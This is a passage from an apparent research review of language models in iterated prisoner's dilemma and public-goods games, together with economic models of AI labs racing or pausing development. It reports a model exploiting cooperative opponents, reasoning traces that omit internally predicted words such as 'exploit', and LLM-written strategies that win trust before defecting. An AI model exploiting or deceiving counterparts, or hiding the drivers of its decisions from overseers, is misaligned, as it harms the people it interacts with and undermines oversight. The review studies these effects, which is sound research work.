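These results are hard to use. The model adapts faster than people in the table and the abstract, but more slowly in the introduction. People cooperated more after the switch according to the text, but less according to the table. It is also unclear what "recovery" means for a rival that never switched.

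The study uses Axelrod's payoffs, under which a player who cooperates on 81.4% of moves can average at most about 3.4 points a round, well below the reported 4.25. The two columns may cover different rounds or use different scales, but Singh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also do not name the models.

Their measure of adaptation is questionable too. When a cooperative rival turned to defection, the model's cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. If the rival now defects permanently, returning to cooperation is a mistake rather than a successful adjustment. Switching the rival's strategy mid-game is still a good idea for race simulations, but a later study would need to score each move against the best response to the rival's new rule.

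### What happens to an unconditional cooperator

The best response to a player that always cooperates is to defect in every round. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines the reasoning a model writes before each move to find out whether the model works this out.

The researchers used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is small enough that researchers can run it themselves and inspect its internals. It played 50 games against each of five scripts: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each game lasted 30 rounds, although the prompt gave a 70% chance of continuing after each one. The model could see the last ten rounds. The researchers stopped its reasoning after every sentence and asked which of the five opponents it was facing and what it would do next. They measured the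 probability the model gave each answer.

| Opponent | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 87.8% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat | 51.4% | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Grim trigger | 20.7% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Random | 26.1% | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Against the unconditional cooperator, the model's probability of defecting was only 0.1 to 0.2 early in the games, when it sometimes mistook the cooperator for another type, but was already 0.92 in rounds 11 to 20. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth and never cooperated again. In another, once it was confident that its opponent always cooperated, it took only about five more sentences to decide to defect.

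Recognizing the opponent can't fully explain the model's defection, because it ended up defecting against everyone. It rarely identified grim trigger or the random player, yet by the last ten rounds it defected against them nearly as often as against the unconditional cooperator. Das and Dube conclude that the model prefers defection when it is uncertain. Identifying a cooperator seems to speed up a shift towards defection that would probably have happened anyway.

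The model lost points by increasingly mistaking tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 10 points in total, compared with 9.8 for alternating and 7.3 for constant defection. The error is understandable because after ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history looks the same for both scripts, and only a cooperative move would reveal the difference. However, in 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

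The model's written reasoning was also incomplete. Das and Dube used a technique that estimates which words the model's internal activity is leading towards. Words such as "exploit" appeared in these estimates more often against the random player and the unconditional cooperator than against the constant defector. In about 74% of the rounds where such words appeared internally, the model never wrote them. The words do not establish intent, because they could refer to exploiting or to being exploited. Still, a researcher who reads only the text may miss part of what drives a decision.

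Affonso reports that Anthropic's larger models cooperated 100% of the time with the script that always cooperates, and much less with the one that always defects. Each model had only one trial per opponent, but the contrast with the DeepSeek model is large. Exploitation therefore depends on the model and the prompt. Das and Dube's prompt asked for the action that "best serves your long-run interest", and by that standard the DeepSeek model's defection was correct.

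### A cautious rival in a race simulation

An Always Safe (AS) developer in a race simulation corresponds to an unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. If a language model cuts corners on safety against AS, the result measures its willingness to take advantage of a rival that will never respond. This is weak evidence of how the model would treat a cautious developer that could speed up in response.

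The best response also differs between the two games. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, one unsafe move is enough to beat AS, so a capable model that recognised AS should make only one or two unsafe moves when the risk is high. None of the five-opponent games tests this, because defection in the prisoner's dilemma carries no risk of a setback.

Playing the same model against both AS and a Conditionally Safe (CS) rival would be more informative, since any difference in its play would show how much retaliation restrains it. But the model would need to be able to tell the two rivals apart. AS and CS make the same moves against a model that always plays safe. If the model always plays unsafe, CS looks like Always Unsafe from the second round, which is why the DeepSeek model misread tit-for-tat. The designer could state the rival's rule in the prompt or begin the race with a few fixed moves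 that reveal it.

### Recognising a textbook strategy

The classic scripts are less useful as test opponents because they are famous. A model's training data probably includes many accounts of tit-for-tat, along with advice on how to play against it. Good play against tit-for-tat may therefore reflect familiarity with the literature rather than an ability to work out how an unknown rival behaves.

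There is direct evidence that models relate their matches to known strategies. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini observed after six cooperative rounds that its opponent was probably playing either "Always Cooperate" or a reciprocal strategy like tit-for-tat. In another match, it justified cooperating in the first round by citing tit-for-tat's record of success. It had miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.3, so it applied the textbook advice where it did not hold.

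Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason and do not merely remember. They point out that the matches had uncertain lengths and included random players and other language models, so a memorised sequence of moves would not have been enough. They also note that models presumably trained on the same literature played in different styles, and that the models' written reasons often fitted their moves. These points are evidence against simple recitation, but a model could still recognise a familiar type of opponent and apply a learned reply to it. Companies also train their models differently, which could produce different styles even from the same literature.

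Some prompts made the game easier to recognize than others. Singh and colleagues named the game. Das and Dube did not, but they called the moves Cooperate and Defect and told the model that it faced "a fixed opponent", which encourages it to look for a rule. Affonso replaced the move names with pairs of neutral letters and shuffled their order, although his standard version kept the textbook payoffs.

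A stronger test would use unfamiliar scripts. A designer could write a rule that responds to the move before last in some rounds and to a running total in others, then compare a model's results against it with its results against tit-for-tat. If the model did much worse against a new rule that was no harder to infer, its familiarity with tit-for-tat would be the likely reason. The race game's scripts have less familiar names, but CS is still tit-for-tat with different labels.

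### The same game with a different prompt

A fixed opponent removes variation in the opponent's strategy, but the wording of the prompt can still affect a model's play, as it did in the AI race. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models against four scripts that cooperate with set probabilities depending on the previous round. Two were extortionate, designed to profit from a partner's cooperation, and two were generous. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often failed to retaliate, so the extortionate scripts could exploit them. Models trained to reason at length tended to favour immediate points, but several became more reciprocal when the prompt included a brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds.

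Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested changes that should not affect how a model plays. Their game had ten rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs. The main model, GPT-5.2, played against four fixed opponents and against a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. Every version of the persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, but the researchers presented it as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table.

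The format had a very large effect against the unconditional cooperator. Defecting against that opponent earns 2 points a round more than cooperating, so average scores can't differ by more than that. The model earned 2.00 points more with the table than with the prose, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. With the list it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which corresponds to defecting in about 27% of rounds. An experimenter who used only one format would have concluded that GPT-5.2 always, never or sometimes exploits a cooperator, depending on the format chosen.

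Two copies playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the prose. Sensitivity to the same change varied widely among other models.

| Model | Shift in cooperation from persona format |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

Ye and colleagues also changed the description of the game while keeping the payoffs fixed. A moralised description increased cooperation compared with a standard game-theory description or one that emphasised risk. Changing how the prompt displayed past moves had much less effect, with most shifts below 0.2 points in payoff and 10 percentage points in cooperation. The researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, but chance could hardly explain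 a shift of 76 points.

Prompt wording is least likely to distort comparisons of one model under one prompt, because the wording stays the same while the opponent or the length of the game changes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 76.8% to 2.2% between two tournaments whose prompts differed only in the stated chance of the game ending, although each tournament ran once. The DeepSeek model's growing tendency to defect within a game is another example. Nobody has tested whether a different prompt would change the size of either effect.

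Rankings of different models are less certain. The 70-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is smaller than the shift that Ye and colleagues produced in GPT-5.2 by reformatting a persona. Affonso's prompts contained no persona and his study did not include GPT-5.2, so this does not overturn his ranking. He also shuffled the labels, which rules out a preference for a particular letter or position. But he did not run his planned tests of different cover stories, stated goals and player personalities at scale, so the ranking has been shown only for the prompt he used.

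Comparisons between separate studies are the weakest, since the models, prompts, opponents and game lengths all differ. The way past moves are displayed is probably a minor problem, since it had little effect in Ye and colleagues' study. The amount of history may matter more, because Das and Dube showed their model only ten rounds, and a longer record might have included the early cooperative moves that distinguish tit-for-tat from a player that always defects.

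## Opponent strategies written by language models

When a language model chooses each move during play, its strategy is hard to know in advance and may change with the prompt. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead had models write strategies before play. A model describes a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain words, a model turns the description into a computer program, and the programs play one another. Each opponent is therefore a scripted adversary, but a model wrote the script and the researchers specified only an attitude.

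The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every kind of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The "refine" prompt made the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. ChatGPT-4o wrote the programs for both models so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison.

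One early scenario involved academics deciding whether to share their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers had to move the story to commercial engineering. Designers who want a model to script a reckless AI developer could run into similar refusals.

### From description to program to play

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to games with more players and includes several complete programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one of them when asked for an "individualistic" strategy, one of the study's four words for selfish. The program plays a game of 20 rounds, in each of which every player either keeps a point or contributes it. Contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players. In a group of four, a player who contributes gives up one point and gets half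 a point back from that contribution.

A summary at the head of the program describes a player that gathers information early, sometimes cooperates in the middle rounds if enough others do, and defects in the last round. The program itself is more exact:

1. In rounds 1 and 2, keep the point.
2. In rounds 3 to 19, count the other players who contributed in the previous round. If there were fewer than two, keep the point. Otherwise, subtract one from the count, divide by the size of the group, and contribute with that probability.
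3. In round 20, keep the point.

The next table, calculated from these rules, shows how the program would play in different company.

| Group | Others who always contribute | Chance of contributing, rounds 3–19 | Average contributions in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 players | 2 | 25% | 4.3 |
| 4 players | 3 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 64 players | 63 | 97% | 16.5 |

The same "selfish" program never contributes in the first group but contributes in most rounds in the last. A reader could not predict this from the label or the summary.

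### How one attitude takes over a population

To find out which attitude would spread, the 2025 study used a Moran process, a model of selection that the mathematician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population has 12 players, each with one attitude. Before every match, a player draws one of the 25 programs written for its attitude. The process repeats three steps:

1. Every player plays a match of 1,000 rounds against every other player, with Axelrod's payoffs.
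2. The process picks one player to copy. A player with twice the total score of another is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.

The process stops when all 12 players share an attitude. Nobody tries a new attitude at random, so one that dies out cannot return.

ChatGPT-4o's strategies from the default prompt show how this works. The table gives each player's average points per round against each kind of rival.

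| Rival | Aggressive player | Cooperative player | Neutral player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

When there are four players of each attitude, aggressive players average 2.08 points a round and the others average 2.47. The first player copied therefore has a 29.6% chance of being aggressive, compared with 33.3% if all players scored equally. Aggressive players face this small disadvantage again at later steps, and only 14% of runs ended with an entirely aggressive population.

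If eight of the 12 players start out aggressive, all three attitudes average 1.94 points, so none has an advantage. Aggression took over in 66% of these runs, close to its 67% starting share. The percentage of runs in which an attitude took over, called its final share, indicates an advantage only if it exceeds the starting share.

### Results for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times per condition, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table gives final shares in the order aggressive / cooperative / neutral for populations that started with four players of each attitude. The last two columns give only the aggressive share, for populations that started with eight aggressive players.

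| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 / 53 / 33% | 16 / 42 / 42% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19 / 48 / 33% | 28 / 38 / 34% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13 / 38 / 49% | 23 / 41 / 36% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 / 49 / 47% | 15 / 37 / 48% | 36% | 41% |
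| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 / 51 / 33% | 37 / 34 / 29% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14 / 42 / 44% | 17 / 33 / 50% | 41% | 61% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies never did better than their starting share. The distinction between cooperative and neutral strategies means little, because both usually opened by cooperating and then played much like tit-for-tat.

Refinement helped the aggressive strategies partly by making them less aggressive. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated more after refinement, which raised their score against cooperative strategies from 2.09 points to 2.57.

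Noise raised the aggressive share in all six equal-start comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since a player can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. Judging by the payoffs, another cause is that noise damages cooperation among the cooperators. With the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies scored 2.99 points against one another without noise and 2.07 with it. The score of its aggressive strategies against them rose only from 1.42 to 1.45.

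### Four Chinese labs

In May 2026, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended the method to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies cooperated 41% of the time against other aggressive ones and 63% against cooperative ones. The figures for GPT-5.4 Mini were 1% and 3%.

A later study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), covered models from four Chinese labs, with 500 runs per condition. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the descriptions into programs. *Not a Monolith* describes using a single model for this step as a departure from the original method, but Willis and colleagues had also used just one. In the May study, by contrast, each company's model wrote its own code.

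The table describes the aggressive strategies from the default prompt in games without noise. The last column is calculated from the study's cooperation rates and payoffs. Two players together earn 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so how often both cooperated in the same round can be worked out from the average rates and payoffs.

| Model | Cooperation with aggressive strategies | Cooperation with cooperative strategies | Both cooperated, against cooperative strategies |
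|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 0% of rounds |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2.5% | 29.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 11.9% | 28.1% | 10% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 28.0% | 32.0% | 18% |

Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies behaved like a player that always defects. Kimi's and GLM's cooperated at similar rates against cooperative strategies, but GLM's sometimes established mutual cooperation, while Kimi's almost never cooperated in the same round as their rival. The same thing happens when suspicious tit-for-tat plays ordinary tit-for-tat, because the two take turns defecting. Kimi's averages would fit if about three in five matches went this way and the rest were mutual defection.

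The final shares for the default prompt, in the same format as before, were:

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 / 53% | 44 / 28 / 28% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 / 49% | 28 / 35 / 37% | 17% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 / 44% | 42 / 29 / 30% | 37% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 / 43% | 35 / 35 / 30% | 45% | 72% |

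Qwen3-Max's strategies were the most uncompromising and took over least often from an equal start without noise. They earned about 1 point a round against every opponent, while the cooperative and neutral strategies earned 3 against each other.

Noise raised the aggressive share for every lab and prompt, and pushed it above a third in seven of the 12 combinations. Flipped moves may not be the only cause, because the models wrote separate strategies for noisy games. A calculation for Qwen3-Max suggests that the scripts mattered too. With this much noise, four players that always defect would average about 1.5 points in an equal-start population, and eight tit-for-tat players about 1.9. Defection would still be at a disadvantage, yet Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies took over in 44% of runs, so its noisy-game scripts must have differed from this simple pairing.

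Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the lab determines how cooperative a model's strategies are. With the default prompt, four of the six differences between labs in the aggressive share from an equal start were statistically significant. But the prompt mattered at least as much. When aggressive players started in the majority, Kimi's aggressive share was 17% with the default prompt and 57% with the prose prompt. From an equal start, the prose prompt raised Kimi's share to 18%, above DeepSeek's 13%, so the paper's tentative grouping of Kimi with Qwen3-Max as the labs most resistant to aggression did not hold with that prompt.

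The 500 runs also make the results look more precise than they are, because they all reuse the same 25 programs per attitude. They measure how those programs perform but can't show whether another 25 from the same model would do as well.

The choice of converter seems to matter less, although the test was limited. Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 rewrite eight of the 75 programs in each set, and the aggressive shares moved by at most four points. The cooperative attitude finished first in nine of 12 combinations, up from six, mainly because it had been nearly tied with the neutral attitude.

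### An "aggressive" developer in a race simulation

These cooperation rates don't apply to an AI race, which has different payoffs, but the label is ambiguous there too. "Aggressive developer" could mean Always Unsafe (AU), which Qwen3-Max's strategies resemble, or Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), the race version of suspicious tit-for-tat.

Whether "aggressive" is read as AU or CAS can reverse a simulation's result. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, a lone AU developer does worse than the Conditionally Safe developers around it, which suggests that caution is stable. But a lone CAS developer does better than its Conditionally Safe rivals, which suggests that caution is unstable. Reports of such simulations therefore need to include the rule itself, along with the prompt and the model that produced it.

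Prompting a model with a goal instead of an attitude still leaves its strategy ambiguous. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger, and GPT-5 used a partly random form of win-stay, lose-shift.

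The number of rivals also matters. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In the game of contributing points, selfish strategies ended up with 60% of the population with groups of four and 89% with groups of 64. The two-player results above are therefore a poor guide to a race among many developers.

### Variety against readability

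The results of the race models depend on a small set of scripted strategies. Language models can reduce this weakness by writing hundreds of strategies, including some the designer would not have thought of. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* reports that language models revising their programs after each tournament produced strategies that won a rival's cooperation before exploiting it, a form of deception missing from race simulations that include only AS, AU, CS and CAS.

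Rival strategies written by a language model are harder for readers to check than simple scripted ones. Always Unsafe takes one line to state, whereas the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues generated 9,216 programs. Readers can inspect all of them, which is an advantage over a model that decides as it plays, but few will inspect many. The researchers also kept programs with faulty strategic logic as long as the code ran, so a program may not match its description.

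One of the printed programs has a flaw that is easy to miss. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a "benevolent" strategy that cooperates at first and, according to its summary, defects once too few players cooperate. The program sets the minimum at half the group and counts its own move. In a two-player game the minimum is one cooperator, so the program's own cooperation always meets it and the program never defects, whatever its rival does. The program also counts consecutive rounds that fell below the minimum, but only the most recent round affects its move.

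Testing can replace some of this reading. Willis and colleagues ran every program through all 5,461 sequences of rivals' moves that can arise in the first seven rounds of a four-player game, and recorded how often it cooperated. For a race simulation, a shorter test would record each generated strategy's moves against AS, AU, CS and CAS. These results hold only for the conditions tested. A four-player test would show that the "benevolent" program defects, but not that it cooperates unconditionally when it has only one rival.

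## A rival that may never stop: trust and transparency in economic race models

So far, each scripted rival's rule has come from a designer, a language model or a process of imitation. Economic theory usually lets both players choose their strategies. The analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium and normally requires threats to be credible, meaning that a player who threatens to race must want to race when the time comes. A scripted adversary can still enter such a model through the players' beliefs. Each player may suspect that its rival will race whatever happens, and even a mistaken suspicion can change what a player does.

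### Two countries racing to be first

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe.

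Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country must weigh this gain, worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), against the cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is worth 24. The table gives a country's expected payoff for a cost below 24 and for one above it.

| Country / rival | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline / baseline | 60 | 60 |
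| Accelerated / baseline | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline / accelerated | 26 | 6 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country gets a higher payoff from accelerating whatever its rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, each country does best by matching its rival. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria, and the countries have to coordinate on the better one.

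However high the cost *c*, a country's best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to all of it. A country that slows down alone gives up its chance of being first without reducing its risk. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the example, a country would then do better to slow down alone if that cut its expected cost by more than 24 points.

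The repeated version adds time. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries then collect interim payoffs: *C* each if both chose baseline, *D* each if both accelerated, and *F* for a country that accelerated alone. If each country has to keep one speed for the whole race, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

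If the countries can instead punish acceleration with grim trigger, the condition, slightly rearranged, becomes

*c* + *p*(*C* − *D*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

If the interim payoffs are all equal and *p* is 0.9, the cost needed for stable caution falls from 24 under fixed speeds to 2.4 under grim trigger. A country that accelerates has an advantage for only one round before its rival accelerates too, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, but the added risk lasts for the rest of the race.

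This result depends partly on the odd assumption that accelerating changes which country reaches AGI first but leaves *p* the same, so it never brings AGI closer. If it did, fewer rounds would remain in which to punish a country for accelerating, and caution would be harder to sustain.

Repetition doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND models, the case for cooperation depends heavily on how dangerous the two countries believe AGI to be.

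### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In 2026 several leading AI developers said they wanted to slow down together. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they also said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace whenever safeguards lag behind capabilities. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes the support that followed from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

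In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two firms that care only about their own profits could slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* that is slower than racing.

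Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows. A constant hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within one unit of time. Because the risk depends on the distance, a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

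Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may push ahead for a time before pausing. Firms that are level race up to a threshold that moves at speed *g*, then keep pace with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause, and if they are too far above it, they race.

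Suppose both firms are at the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If they race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. If they advance with the threshold, their profits grow at 0.5 with no risk. Both prefer pacing when the hazard is above 0.5. In general, they prefer it when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If the rival will race whatever the leader does, slowing to the threshold speed reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here, and keeps the leader safe only until the rival catches up. The leader gains from slowing down only when the hazard is above 1. These two comparisons produce three regions.

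| Effective hazard | Can racing be an equilibrium? | Can lasting pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table describes strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Even in the bottom row, the firms don't pace from every starting point. A leader that starts far above the threshold may still race forever, because it would give up too much growth by waiting for safety and would still be in danger while it waited.

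In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, even when the payoffs and the risk stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold and a rival slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does best to slow down and wait, and both firms are then permanently safe. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races.

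Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. As in the Han model, developers consider only their own losses, so a firm that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at a lower hazard.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the capability. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before the rival can respond, and the rival's later retaliation doesn't take that lead away.

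Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Between the two, it can survive only up to a maximum lag. The next table applies the paper's formula to the growth rates above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | Any |

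The unit of time is long enough that a firm racing for one unit multiplies its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. Firms that see little danger in racing can tolerate very little secrecy, and this pattern matters more than the absolute figures.

The lag could be shorter if outsiders reported on internal models. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to a company as its employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the practice. In this model, such openness can make pacing easier to sustain and never makes it harder, but it doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. Openness can also do harm once firms doubt each other's motives.

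### A race with one chance to stop

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had asked why an agreement to pause is so hard to enforce. They took up a remark Hassabis made at the World Economic Forum in January, that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

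In the model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. It is as if reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger the disaster.

Suppose at first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that both know they are dealing with a rational rival. The race then has an upper bound. To find it, imagine a firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level. Going further raises its profit at some percentage rate and exposes everything it has to disaster at the hazard rate. The bound is the first level at which the hazard is at least as high as the growth in profit. The proof has three steps:

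1. If one firm stops at the bound, the other sees this. It now faces a stationary rival, and growth no longer justifies the risk, so it stops too.
2. Either firm can therefore end the race at the bound by stopping there.
3. A firm that goes on instead earns at most what it would earn by advancing against a stationary rival, since a moving rival takes some of its profit and may prolong the danger. Even that is worth less than stopping, so nobody passes the bound.

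The argument works backwards from the last firm still racing, and it extends to more than two firms. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started racing.

The upper bound limits the race but doesn't make it safe. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rises as the two firms advance, and the market grows with their capabilities. If each firm always receives half the market, the race ends at a level of 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If a lead brings a moderately larger share, the race ends between 1.9 and 3.5, where the hazard is between 0.43 and 0.8.

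### When news of a stop arrives late

A real company can't immediately see that a competitor has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh next add a random delay before the news arrives. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues.

They illustrate this with a race that has already reached the bound, so that each firm would like to stop if the other did. Profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard is 1 and the discount rate 0.1. The value of each outcome, as a multiple of the firm's current profit per unit of time, is then:

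- 10 if both stop now, because their profits are safe and constant (1/0.1);
- 1.18 if both race until disaster, because profits grow at 0.25 but the hazard is 1 (1/0.85);
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does (1/1.35).

If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and another in which both stop. In the racing equilibrium, neither firm gains by stopping first, because its rival would probably learn of it too late. If the news arrives faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

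The firms may still delay because each would rather stop second and gain a small but lasting lead, even though both bear the risk of waiting. As detection gets faster, this lead shrinks but the risk of waiting does not, so the expected delay becomes short.

In the general formula, firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous and need faster news when they are less patient. A delay of 15 is extremely long. With a hazard of 1, the firms have only about a 6% chance of surviving until the news arrives, and the gamble is worthwhile because peace is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

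### The committed racer

Fudenberg and Koh next drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival would stop if it saw the firm stop. Each firm may now be a committed racer that never stops. They call this racer a "crazy type", an idea they take from David Kreps and Robert Wilson's 1982 work on predation between firms. It is an Always Unsafe developer among players who optimise. Trust in this model is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

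Suppose news that a firm has stopped takes 2 units of time on average to reach its rival, and everything else is as in the example. A firm that stops first and waits for a rational rival to find out has an expected value of 3.24. A firm that keeps racing after its rival has stopped, until it learns of this and stops too, has an expected value of 5.45.

These values give rational firms two ways to end the race. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. This beats racing forever if

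trust × 3.24 + (1 − trust) × 0.74 ≥ 1.18,

which requires a trust of at least 17.4%. Or both can stop on the same date without waiting for news. A firm is then tempted to race on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping on the date is better if

trust × 10 + (1 − trust) × 0.74 ≥ trust × 5.45 + (1 − trust) × 1.18,

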